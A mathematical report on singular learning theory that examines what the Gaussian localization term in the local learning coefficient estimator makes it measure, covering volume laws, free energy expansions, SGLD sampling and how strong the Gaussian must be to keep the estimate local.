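# What a Gaussian localization term makes the learning coefficient estimator measure

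## The estimator and the Gaussian term that holds it near one parameter

Around any minimum of a loss function lies a set of parameters that do almost as well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) of that minimum measures how fast the set shrinks as less extra loss is allowed. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, to which classical large-sample theory does not apply. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) proposed an estimator that scales to neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image classifiers, transformer language models and linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. The LLC can also be used to follow a network through training. *From Global to Local*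 (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports that changes in the LLC accompany qualitative changes in the network's behaviour.

The estimator differs from the definition in one way. The definition is restricted to a small ball around the minimum. The estimator instead samples from a distribution over the whole parameter space, with a Gaussian factor that keeps the samples near the trained parameter. This substitution is convenient, but its effect on the estimate is not obvious.

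### Losses, minima and singular models

A statistical model with parameters w assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each output y given an input x. Its training loss on n data points is the average negative log-probability,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w).

The population loss L(w) is the expectation of the same quantity over the distribution that produced the data. For regression with Gaussian noise, both losses equal mean squared error up to constants. A minimum w* is a parameter with no lower population loss in its neighbourhood, and the loss excess at w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). The LLC is a property of L, but it has to be estimated from L_n.

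A model is singular, roughly, when its parameters can change without changing the function it computes. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if its map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and its Fisher information matrix (which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small parameter changes) is positive definite everywhere. They call any other model singular. Networks with ReLU units are singular because their maps are not one-to-one. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged.

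Near the minimum of a regular model, the loss curves upward in every direction, and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes it well. Singular models have minima where the curvature is zero in some directions. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* shows why counting only the curved directions doesn't repair the classical theory. At some minima the whole Hessian is zero, so the count gives an effective dimension of zero, as it would for a constant loss, even though the loss isn't constant. The simplest example is w⁴ at w = 0.

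### The volume law

Singular learning theory counts volume instead of directions. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around w* whose loss excess is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ, written λ(w*) when the minimum matters, is the LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity, equal to 1 in the simplest case. The ball has to be small, because a larger one can take in other minima with other exponents.

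For K = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with K at most ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With d squared terms, the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, the value for every regular model with d parameters. In one dimension, K = w² gives an interval of length 2√ε and K = w⁴ gives one of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. If ε is divided by sixteen, the first interval shrinks to a quarter of its length and the second to half. A smaller λ means a more degenerate minimum, around which the volume of parameters with K at most ε shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

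The multiplicity m exceeds 1 when several degenerate directions tie for the smallest exponent. For K = w₁²w₂² with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the area where K is at most ε is 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), by a calculation made for this report. So λ = 1/2, as for a single squared coordinate, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The logarithm comes from the origin, where two lines of minima cross.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives a general method for finding λ and m. A theorem of Hironaka supplies new coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element picks up factors |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all coordinate patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach that value. For example, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian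 Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) describes a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which has λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2. Finding such coordinates is generally infeasible for a network of any substantial size, so λ usually has to be estimated. Hitchcock and Hoogland name deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them) as a setting where recent work has supplied exact values.

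### From volume to free energy

The route to an estimate runs through Bayesian statistics. Put a prior density φ(w) on the parameters and define the free energy

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

A low free energy means that the model and the prior together give the data a high probability. Watanabe's central result is the expansion

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder of constant order,

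where w* is a minimum of L over the whole parameter set and λ is the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among all such minima.

The volume law makes the form of this expansion easy to see if we replace the training loss with the population loss. A parameter with loss excess K has weight exp(−nK). Parameters with K far above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and those with K around 1/n or below fill a volume of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of that volume gives the two middle terms. The hard part of the theorem is handling the randomness of L_n, which Watanabe does under conditions that include a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set and a bound on how much the log-likelihood ratio can fluctuate where its mean is small. In the regular case, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

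Lau and colleagues take the same formula and restrict the integral to a ball around one chosen minimum, w*. The expansion still holds, with λ(w*) and the multiplicity at w*, if no point in the ball has lower loss than w* and no point in it with the same loss is more degenerate.

### Reading the exponent off an average

λ can be estimated from an average over samples, which takes much less computation than the high-dimensional integral that defines a free energy. The tempered posterior is the distribution proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w), where β is the inverse temperature. A small β flattens the distribution and lets it spread over parameters with higher loss. Below, t = nβ denotes the factor multiplying the loss.

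Start with K = w² on the line, with a flat prior and no sampling noise in the loss. The density exp(−tw²) is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(2t), so the average of K is 1/(2t) and the average of tK is exactly 1/2. That is λ, and it holds for every t. For K = w⁴, one integration by parts gives an average of exactly 1/4, again λ. For w₁² + w₂², each coordinate contributes a half and the total is 1. (These are calculations made here, though the first is just the variance of a Gaussian.)

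For a general K, let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tK(w)) φ(w). The argument from the last section gives Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). The average of K is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to t, so

average of tK = λ − (m−1)/log t + smaller terms.

The average of tK is the rate at which log Z falls as log t increases. It gives the exponent at excess losses of order 1/t, and its limit as t grows is the LLC. Chen and Murfet (2025) accordingly describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*.

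The correction from the multiplicity shrinks slowly as t grows. For the crossing lines K = w₁²w₂² on the same square as before, the average, also calculated for this report, is 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96), up to a term that is negligible at the sample sizes below. With a thousand data points and β = 1/log n, t is about 145 and the average is 0.36. With a million data points, the average is 0.42. So an estimate can be well below the true value of 1/2 even when the sampler works correctly and there is no Gaussian term.

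Real data add noise, which makes the choice of temperature matter. Watanabe's 2012 paper (the journal version is from 2013) estimates the free energy itself. The free energy equals the average of nL_n integrated over β from 0 to 1, an identity called thermodynamic integration; Imai (2019), *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, gives a compact account. Exactly one β between 0 and 1 therefore makes the average equal to the free energy. The average exceeds nL_n(w*) by about λ/β, and the free energy exceeds it by about λ log n, so the two are equal at roughly β = 1/log n. Watanabe proves that the exact value approaches this as n grows, and calls the average at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. Computing it requires samples at only one temperature and no knowledge of λ.

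His main theorem is slightly more general. For β = β₀/log n with any positive constant β₀,

average of nL_n = n L_n(w*) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a remainder of constant order,

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero that depends on the data. The leading term comes from a ratio of gamma functions, Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ), which is just λ. Letting β go to zero matters in the proof, because it makes the noise in the training loss a small perturbation. Subtract nL_n(w*), multiply by β, and what remains is λ plus an error of size √(λβ/2). When the model can represent the true distribution, U_n has variance below 1, so for λ = 1/4 the leading random error has a standard deviation of at most 0.13 at a thousand data points and 0.10 at a million (figures calculated here). That is large next to 0.25. For regular models U_n is zero and the problem disappears.

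### The localized posterior and the estimate

WBIC concerns the whole parameter set and so yields the global learning coefficient. Someone who has trained a network wants the coefficient at the parameter that training found. Lau and colleagues therefore sample from what is here called the localized posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² ),

and define the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ [ average of L_n(w) under this distribution − L_n(w*) ].

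The loss term gives more weight to parameters that fit the data better, and t = nβ sets how much more. The second term is a Gaussian centred on w*, with localization strength γ. In any direction where the loss is completely flat, the Gaussian alone sets the spread of the samples, with standard deviation 1/√γ. The estimate subtracts L_n(w*), the loss at the minimum, from the average loss of the samples. This leaves an excess of about λ/t, which is multiplied by t to give about λ.

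The original proposal fixed β at 1/log n. Chen and Murfet report that other values have proved more convenient because the sampler behaves better. They justify this with Watanabe's theorem, which allows β = β₀/log n for any constant β₀ but does not cover a β that stays fixed as n grows. Later papers have otherwise kept the formula. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, uses it for transformers and leaves n, β and γ for the user to choose.

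To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method from Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. With step size h, each update is

w ← w + (h/2) [ −nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ (w* − w) ] + noise,

where L_batch is the loss on a small random batch of data and the noise is Gaussian with variance h in every coordinate. The first term in the brackets pushes the sampler downhill. The second is a spring that pulls it back towards w*, harder the further it has strayed. The noise stops it from settling. Without the noise this would be ordinary gradient descent on a loss with an added penalty for leaving w*.

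The recipe comes from physics, and Hitchcock and Hoogland trace it to the Langevin diffusion. This random process in continuous time follows half the gradient of a log-density plus Brownian motion, and has that density as its long-run distribution. The bracket above is the gradient of the log of the localized posterior, with the batch used in place of the full data set. Discrete time steps and batches both introduce errors. Welling and Teh's convergence argument assumes that the step size shrinks towards zero, but Lau and colleagues keep it fixed. Their procedure starts at w*, runs the update many times while recording the loss, averages the recorded losses, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. The result depends on the step size and run length as well as on the sampler's target distribution.

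### Why a Gaussian and not a ball

In theory, Lau and colleagues should sample inside a ball. They write that the free energy of a ball is not easy to compute, so they use the Gaussian as a surrogate for the restricted domain. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as replacing a hard restriction with a softer weighting.

A gradient-based sampler is awkward to confine to a ball. The wall contributes no gradient inside the ball, so nothing steers the sampler away before it steps through, and an extra rule must then reject or reflect the step. In high dimension, this would happen constantly. In a ball of a thousand dimensions, all but about 0.004 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius (a calculation made here), so a sampler that can move freely along flat directions would spend nearly all its time near the wall.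 The Gaussian adds one term to each update, γ(w* − w), and needs no such rule.

Nor was the device new. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, had already trained networks by maximising

log ∫ exp( −f(x′) − (γ/2) |x − x′|² ) dx′,

where f is the training loss and x the current parameter. They call this quantity local entropy, and credit earlier work by Baldassi and others on shallow networks with discrete weights. Apart from its sign, it is the free energy of a Gaussian-localized posterior, with f an average loss and therefore t = 1. Their algorithm even runs SGLD with the same spring term in an inner loop, then moves x towards the average of the samples. The aim was different: entropy-SGD looks for a parameter in a wide valley, whereas Lau and colleagues hold the parameter fixed and measure the valley.

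Lau and colleagues tested this connection on a network of 1.9 million parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. As they had predicted, minima from entropy-SGD had lower estimates than minima from ordinary stochastic gradient descent. All the estimates were on the order of 1,000. This is decent evidence that the estimate responds to the kind of flatness that entropy-SGD seeks. It can't show that the estimate equals the LLC, because the optimiser and the estimator use the same Gaussian and nobody knows the true value for this network.

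### One letter, two opposite meanings

Lau and colleagues write B_γ(w*) for a ball of radius γ, and a few lines later use γ for the precision (inverse variance) of the Gaussian. They then treat the free energy of the Gaussian version "with γ" as a proxy for that of the ball "with γ", although increasing the radius loosens the hold on w* while increasing the precision tightens it. At γ = 100, the ball has radius 100 and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1. Chen and Murfet also use γ in both ways, as does *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) avoids the clash by giving the Gaussian a variance σ². From here on, γ is always the precision, so a larger γ means a tighter hold.

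A Gaussian makes distant parameters less likely but, unlike a ball, does not exclude them. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* asserts that the estimate is always positive because w* is a local minimum of the training loss. That would follow in a ball small enough that w* has the lowest loss in it, but it can fail with a Gaussian. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates in practice, which can arise when the sampler moves to a region of lower loss than where it started.

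Watanabe's theorem applies to compact parameter sets, such as closed balls. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the result for a compact neighbourhood of the minimum, but acknowledge that the Gaussian in their own experiments does not meet this condition because its support is not compact. Every other minimum of the loss, however far away, keeps some weight in the localized posterior. Is the estimate then still λ(w*), or is it the learning coefficient of some larger region that the Gaussian includes?

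## The definition by a small ball, and how small the ball must be

Lau and colleagues define the LLC inside a closed ball B centred on w*, which has a sharp boundary, unlike the localized posterior. The ball may give the LLC of w* or of some other point, depending on what else it contains.

### The local zeta function

The definition requires that no point in B has lower loss than w*. The loss excess K is then zero at w* and nowhere negative in B. Besides the volume law, Lau and colleagues give an equivalent definition through the local zeta function,

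ζ(z) = ∫_B K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior, rescaled to have total mass one in the ball. The integral is finite when z is positive. The function extends to negative z except at isolated points, called poles, where it becomes infinite. The pole nearest zero lies at z = −λ, and its order is the multiplicity m. With a flat prior on the interval from −1 to 1, for example, K = w² gives ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1), with a pole at −1/2, and K = w⁴ gives 1/(4z + 1), with a pole at −1/4. These match the exponents found earlier from volumes.

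To see why the two definitions agree, suppose V(ε) = cε^λ. The volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is cλε^(λ−1) dε. Multiplying this by ε^z and integrating from 0 to some ε₀ gives cλ ε₀^(z+λ)/(z + λ), which has its pole at z = −λ.

λ can also be described without complex analysis. For a positive number s, the integral of K^(−s) over the ball is finite when s is below λ and infinite when s is at least λ. The name "real log canonical threshold" comes from this threshold.

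The free energy expansion also requires that no point in B with the same loss as w* has a smaller LLC. For analytic losses, this restricts only the radius of B, so a minimum with more degenerate neighbours still has an LLC of its own.

### What changes as the ball grows

K^(−s) is never negative, so enlarging the ball can't decrease its integral. If the integral is infinite on a small ball, it is infinite on every larger one. The coefficient of the ball can therefore only stay the same or fall as the ball grows, provided that w* still has the lowest loss in the ball.

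Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define λ(w*) as the limit of the ball's coefficient as the radius shrinks to zero. They prove that for an analytic loss (one that equals a convergent power series near every point) the coefficient stops changing below some positive radius. The proof uses Hironaka's coordinates, in which finitely many patches cover a closed ball and each patch gives finitely many candidate values (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). As the radius shrinks, the coefficient can only increase or stay the same, and it can only take values from this finite list, so it must become constant before the radius reaches zero.

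The coefficient of a larger ball is the smallest coefficient at any point in it. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved this for any compact region defined by finitely many analytic inequalities, such as a closed ball, and showed that some point attains the minimum. Each point has a small neighbourhood on which the local geometry alone determines the coefficient. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the integral of K^(−s) splits into finitely many pieces. The pieces are non-negative and can't cancel, so the first to become infinite as s increases sets the threshold. Points where K is positive contribute no pole, so only the lowest-loss points affect the minimum. For a region U, this minimum is λ(U).

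Together, these results show that in a small enough ball the coefficient equals both λ(w*) and the minimum LLC over all equally good points in the ball, so none of those points can have an LLC below λ(w*). Every analytic minimum therefore has balls that meet the added requirement.

The same fact makes λ lower semicontinuous on the set of equally good minima. If a sequence of these minima approaches w*, the LLC may drop at w* but can't jump up. Semicontinuity follows from monotonicity alone, but the positive radius needs something like analyticity. Without analyticity, minima with LLCs such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 could accumulate at a minimum whose LLC is 0.5, and every ball around that minimum would break the requirement. One can build such a loss on the line from pieces |w − w_i|^(p_i), with exponents p_i that decrease to 2. Muta and Imaizumi point out that tanh, sigmoid and GELU activations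 are analytic but ReLU is not, so their result doesn't directly cover ReLU networks.

The multiplicity m needs more care than Lau and colleagues give it. Lin compares pairs (λ, m) and, when two points have the same λ, ranks the one with the larger m as more degenerate. For the crossing lines K = w₁²w₂², λ is 1/2 everywhere on the lines, but m rises from 1 to 2 at the crossing. A ball that reaches the crossing meets the requirement on λ, but its free energy contains a log log n term that is absent from the expansion with m = 1, and its estimate has the slow logarithmic correction described earlier.

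None of this gives the critical radius for an actual network. That radius depends on the distance to the nearest equally good point with a smaller LLC, and Lin calls finding the points of smallest coefficient a difficult problem by itself.

### A more degenerate point on the same valley floor

The loss K = x²y⁴ shows how the radius matters. It comes from a tiny network in Graziani (2026), *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. The network multiplies its input by a weight y, squares the result in a single hidden unit, and multiplies that by an output weight x. When the target function is zero, K is proportional to x²y⁴. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, Graziani finds a coefficient of 1/4 for this target and 1/2 for any other target that the network can represent inside the square.

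The minima of K form two lines, x = 0 and y = 0. Near a point w* = (0, a) with a > 0, y⁴ is nearly constant, so K behaves like a⁴x² and the LLC is 1/2. Near a point (b, 0) with b ≠ 0, K behaves like b²y⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. At the origin, the LLC is the smaller of these two values, 1/4.

The line y = 0 lies at distance a from w*. A disc around w* with radius less than a contains only minima with LLC 1/2, so its coefficient is 1/2. A disc with radius greater than a includes part of the line, and its coefficient is 1/4. A disc with radius exactly a touches the line only at the origin. Near the origin, this disc is roughly the region y ≥ x²/(2a), over which the integral of K^(−s) is finite only for s below 3/10, so the coefficient is 3/10 (calculated here). Lin gives examples of the same effect for wedge-shaped regions, and proves that a boundary through a point can raise the coefficient there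 but never lower it.

The critical radius shrinks with a. The minimum at (0, 0.01) has an LLC of 1/2, but only discs of radius below 0.01 give that value. At a = 0, every disc gives 1/4. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the line x = 0 except at the origin, where it drops, which is a simple example of lower semicontinuity.

At a finite t, the edge of the region must also stay some distance from the line. The table gives the average of tK for a = 1, with a flat prior, β = 1/log n and no sampling noise. The regions are squares centred on w* instead of discs, because squares make the integrals easy. All the values were calculated for this report.

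| Half-width of the square | Limit as t grows | 1,000 data points | 1,000,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

With a thousand data points, the average for the square of half-width 0.8 is well below 1/2, even though the square stops 0.2 short of the line y = 0. Within about t^(−1/4) of that line, tK is below 1 for every x between −1 and 1, so the loss hardly constrains x there. This distance is 0.29 with a thousand data points, so the region reaches into the square. With a million, the distance is 0.06, which is less than the gap, and the average is 0.50.

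Curvature offers a partial check on whether a ball is too large. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ(w*). Their proof changes coordinates so that K becomes a sum of squares, one for each curved direction, plus a remainder in the other directions. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ, and the remainder can't lower λ. At (0, a) the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2a⁴, so λ(w*) is at least 1/2, and a ball with coefficient 1/4 must contain a more degenerate point. I would be less confident in practice, because a low estimate can also come from a finite t, as the 0.35 in the table shows. The eigenvalue can also be very small. At a = 0.1 it is 0.0002, which is hard to tell from zero in a large network.

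### A separate basin behind a barrier

A ball can also reach a more degenerate minimum that has no connection to w* along the valley floor. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, has an example from economics. A worker tries to explain a poor career by ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. With b a constant strictly between 0 and 1, the loss excess is

K = ½ q² [ (c − b)² + (q − c)² ].

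It vanishes on the line q = 0, where the worker has no ability and circumstances make no difference. It also vanishes at the isolated point (b, b), where circumstances exactly cancel a positive ability. Jin computes an LLC of 1/2 on the line and 1 at the point.

A disc centred on w* = (b, b) has coefficient 1 if its radius is below b and 1/2 if its radius is above b. This resembles the change in x²y⁴, but here a barrier separates the minima. Any path from (b, b) to the line must cross q = b/2, where K is at least b⁴/64, and one path through the lowest point there rises no higher, so the barrier's height is b⁴/64 (a calculation made here). The barrier does not affect the disc's coefficient, which depends only on the volume of low-loss parameters inside the disc.

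Whether a sampler crosses the lowest pass, however, depends on t. The density at the top of the pass is exp(−tb⁴/64) times the density at the minimum. For b = 1/2 and a thousand data points, this factor is 0.87, so the barrier hardly hinders the sampler. With a million data points it is about 10⁻³¹, and a sampler that starts at (b, b) will almost never cross. The valley floor of x²y⁴ has no such barrier. The loss is constant from (0, a) to the origin, so a larger t does not block the route, and the recorded loss does not show when the sampler leaves the neighbourhood of w*.

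A sampler that explores the whole region ends up mostly near the more degenerate minima. Jin proves that the ordinary posterior (β = 1) on a compact, convex region concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest LLC. Up to logarithmic factors, the odds between two minima grow as the number of observations, n, raised to the difference between their LLCs. In the career example, the odds in favour of the line grow like √n.

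If the other basin's minimum is higher than the loss at w*, the basin doesn't affect the coefficient, however flat it is. If its minimum is lower, the ball violates the first requirement and monotonicity also fails. An example is the one-dimensional loss L = w⁴(w − 1)(w − 2), with w* = 0. Intervals from −r to r have coefficient 1/4 up to r = 1. Between r = 1 and r = 1.73, the loss is lowest at the right-hand end of the interval, where its slope is nonzero, so the coefficient is 1. Beyond r = 1.73, the interval contains an ordinary quadratic minimum with loss −1.77, and the coefficient is 1/2.

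In that last case, the estimate does not converge to 1/2, because it subtracts the loss at w* instead of the lowest loss in the region. With r = 2 and a thousand data points, it would be about −255. (These values were also calculated for this report.) A negative estimate can therefore indicate a lower basin, but a more degenerate point at the same loss produces a positive, plausible estimate.

### Convergence inside a strict neighbourhood

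So far the sampling noise in the loss has played no part. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* contains a convergence theorem for the estimate on real data, with the samples strictly confined to a neighbourhood U of w*. The paper extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, so its loss is the regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. If β goes to zero and nβ goes to infinity as n grows, then

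nβ [ average of L_n over the posterior restricted to U − L_n(w*) ] → λ(U) in probability.

Both β = 1/log n and β = 1/√n satisfy the two conditions, so the theorem allows a wider choice of β than Watanabe's β₀/log n.

Its assumptions are fairly strong. The parameter space is compact, the prior is positive and analytic, and the policy depends analytically on the parameters. The paper's own experiments use ReLU networks, which violate the last assumption. U must be small enough that w* has the lowest loss in U and finitely many of Hironaka's patches cover U. Near the globally optimal parameters, no possible trajectory may contribute negatively to the regret. This holds, for instance, when the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. According to the paper, log-likelihood losses generally fail this condition. For those losses, the corresponding result comes from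 applying Watanabe's theorem to a compact neighbourhood, as Lau and colleagues do with the free energy.

A local minimum that is not a global one requires a further assumption, called relatively finite variance. The loss of a single data point at w minus its loss at w* has mean K(w). The assumption is that, for some constant C, the mean square of this difference is at most C·K(w) throughout a neighbourhood of w*. The random variation between data points must therefore shrink as K(w) does.

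A rough calculation shows why this is enough. The samples that matter have K of about 1/t, so the sum of n differences has a standard deviation of at most about √(nC/t) = √(C/β). The exponent of the posterior multiplies this sum by β, so the noise is at most about √(Cβ), which vanishes as β goes to zero.

Suppose instead that the model's predictions change along the valley floor while its population loss stays the same. K is zero there, but the differences for single data points are not, so the assumption fails. Noise from the particular data set then makes the exponent vary along the floor by an amount of order β√n. At β = 1/log n, this factor grows from 4.6 for a thousand data points to 72 for a million.

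When the model can represent the true distribution exactly, every global minimum satisfies the assumption. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The assumption is even harder to check at a local minimum that is not global, where training may well end.

In the reinforcement learning setting, if w* is globally optimal, the theorem allows β to approach any finite limit, even a positive one, as long as nβ still goes to infinity. The sign condition forces almost every trajectory to contribute zero regret at an optimal policy, so the noise fades faster than the variance assumption alone would guarantee.

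Even when every assumption holds, the limit is λ(U), which equals λ(w*) only if U contains no equally good point with a smaller LLC. If the neighbourhood U is too large, more data won't correct the estimate. For x²y⁴ at (0, a), with samples confined to a disc of radius greater than a, more data only brings the estimate closer to 1/4.

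## What the estimate converges to, and how strong the Gaussian must be to keep it local

Lau and colleagues raise this question in an appendix and leave it open. They write the free energy of the Gaussian version as

F_n(w*, γ) = n L_n(w*) + λ̃(w*) log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder,

where λ̃(w*) is a coefficient that they do not yet identify with the LLC. Watanabe's proofs, they note, extend directly to the localized posterior, so the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n has the same leading terms. The estimate therefore measures λ̃(w*). They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*) "given certain conditions on γ", and leave both the proof and the conditions to future work. All their experiments agree with the conjecture. However, the experiments with known answers compare the estimate with the global learning coefficient, so they can't tell a local value from a global one.

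If γ stays fixed as the amount of data grows, λ̃(w*) is the global learning coefficient when w* is a global minimum; otherwise, the estimate decreases without bound.

### A fixed Gaussian drops out of the limit

Suppose the parameter space is compact, and let D be the greatest distance from w* to any point in it. The factor exp(−(γ/2)|w − w*|²) then lies between exp(−γD²/2) and 1 everywhere. Putting it into the integral for the free energy can raise the free energy by at most γD²/2. This amount does not depend on n, so the Gaussian changes the constant term and leaves the coefficient of log n alone. That coefficient is the one for the whole space, as if there were no Gaussian. (The bound is a calculation made here.)

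The bound is an instance of a general fact. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) notes that the log canonical threshold at a point and its order do not depend on the weighting function, as long as that function is nonzero there. Jin likewise proves for the posterior that neither the LLC of a minimum nor the set of best-fitting parameters with the smallest LLC depends on the prior. A ball is an exception because it amounts to a prior that is zero outside it.

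*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* draws the same conclusion for the estimator. Because the Gaussian is positive everywhere, the limit of the estimate for large nβ does not depend on the variance σ² = 1/γ. The paper's convergence theorem covers only a small neighbourhood in which w* has the lowest loss, but the Gaussian version samples the whole space, so extending the theorem to it is safe only if w* has the lowest loss in the whole space. The limit is then the global learning coefficient. The paper does not state this value explicitly; it is an inference from the paper's results.

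The variance does affect how quickly the estimate approaches the limit. The paper observes that, for any neighbourhood of w* and any fixed nβ, a small enough σ² keeps all the samples inside the neighbourhood with probability close to 1. The order of the limits therefore matters. The estimate tends to the global coefficient if t goes to infinity first, but to zero if γ does, because the samples then collapse onto w*. The estimate can give λ(w*) only between these extremes, when γ is chosen with t taken into account.

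Neural networks usually have an unbounded parameter space, where the Gaussian factor has no positive lower bound, but part of the argument still holds. Any other global minimum w′ has a small ball around it on which the Gaussian is at least some positive constant. That ball contributes at least a constant times t^(−λ(w′)) to the integral, so the coefficient of log t can't exceed λ(w′). A Gaussian with fixed γ therefore can't permanently exclude a more degenerate minimum, however far away it is.

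### When another basin has lower loss

Now suppose that w* is a local minimum and that another basin has loss lower by Δ, with learning coefficient λ′. As t grows with γ fixed, the factor exp(tΔ) eventually outweighs any fixed penalty for distance, and the samples move to the lower basin. Their average loss there is about L(w*) − Δ + λ′/t. The estimate subtracts L(w*) and multiplies by t, which gives

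λ̂ ≈ λ′ − tΔ.

With Δ = 0.01 and t = 10⁴, the estimate is λ′ − 100. It falls linearly as t grows, at a rate equal to the difference in loss between the basins, so it doesn't converge to any learning coefficient.

A positive estimate, however, is only weak evidence that the sampler found no lower loss. The estimate cannot fall below −t times the greatest possible drop in loss, and this limit is close to zero when t is small or the loss at w* is already close to its lower bound.

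*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* shows how much this matters in experiments on a network trained to satisfy a heat equation. The loss is the average squared error in the equation. The likelihood divides the squared error by 2σ², so the assumed noise level σ sets how strongly the loss counts. This σ is separate from the variance of the localizing Gaussian, for which the paper uses γ = 1. Estimates were often negative with σ = 0.01, so the paper rejected that value and used σ = 1, which gave about 9.5 in every run.

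With 256 data points and β = 1/log n, the factor multiplying the squared error is about 23 at σ = 1 and 230,000 at σ = 0.01. The paper reports a trained loss of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵. Since a squared error can't fall below zero, the lowest possible estimate is about −4.3 at σ = 0.01 and −0.0004 at σ = 1 (calculated here). The larger noise level made the effect of visiting regions of lower loss too small to notice in the estimate, but didn't keep the sampler away from them.

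The value of 9.5 also doesn't look very local. With a factor of 23, it means that the samples had an average squared error of about 0.41, more than 20,000 times the trained loss. The paper concludes from the steady value that different training runs lead to the same flat region. But a sampler that accepts errors this large may well have wandered over a large region that contains all of the trained parameters, and it would then return the same value from each of them.

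Low estimates early in training have a simpler cause, which is that the parameter is not yet at a minimum, so the sampler can reduce the loss by moving downhill. The paper therefore warns against reading small estimates at early checkpoints as low complexity.

Lau and colleagues suggest correcting negative estimates with a smaller step size, a shorter run or a larger γ. In their experiments on image classifiers, they removed the rare negative and divergent runs by hand. This is reasonable, but it misses runs that move into an equally good, more degenerate region, because their estimates stay positive.

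### Weighing two regions against each other

At a finite t, the Gaussian can keep the estimate local if it is strong enough. The required strength comes from comparing the posterior mass of two regions. Let A be the region around w*, with coefficient λ. Let B be a region at distance R, with coefficient λ′ and loss lower by Δ. Write p for B's share of the posterior mass. The estimate is then a weighted average,

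λ̂ ≈ (1 − p) λ + p (λ′ − tΔ).

By the volume law, A has mass of about t^(−λ), up to constants and logarithms. B has mass of about t^(−λ′), multiplied by exp(tΔ) for its lower loss and by exp(−γR²/2) for its distance. Dividing the masses and taking the logarithm gives the log odds of B against A:

log odds ≈ tΔ + (λ − λ′) log t − γR²/2.

B dominates when this expression is positive, and the Gaussian makes B's contribution negligible when it is well below zero. Every threshold in the rest of this section comes from the formula, which is this report's own calculation. It treats the Gaussian as constant across B and ignores its effect on the shape of A, so it gives only the scale of the required γ.

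As with the ball, the height of any barrier between A and B does not matter here, although a short run may never cross the barrier.

It also doesn't matter if the samples leak into an exact copy of A. For example, exchanging two hidden units in a network gives a different parameter with the same loss and the same LLC. For such a copy, λ′ = λ and Δ = 0, so the weighted average is λ for any value of p.

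### The strength needed against a lower basin

When Δ is positive and t is large, the term tΔ usually dominates the logarithm. The Gaussian then shuts B out when

γ > 2tΔ / R².

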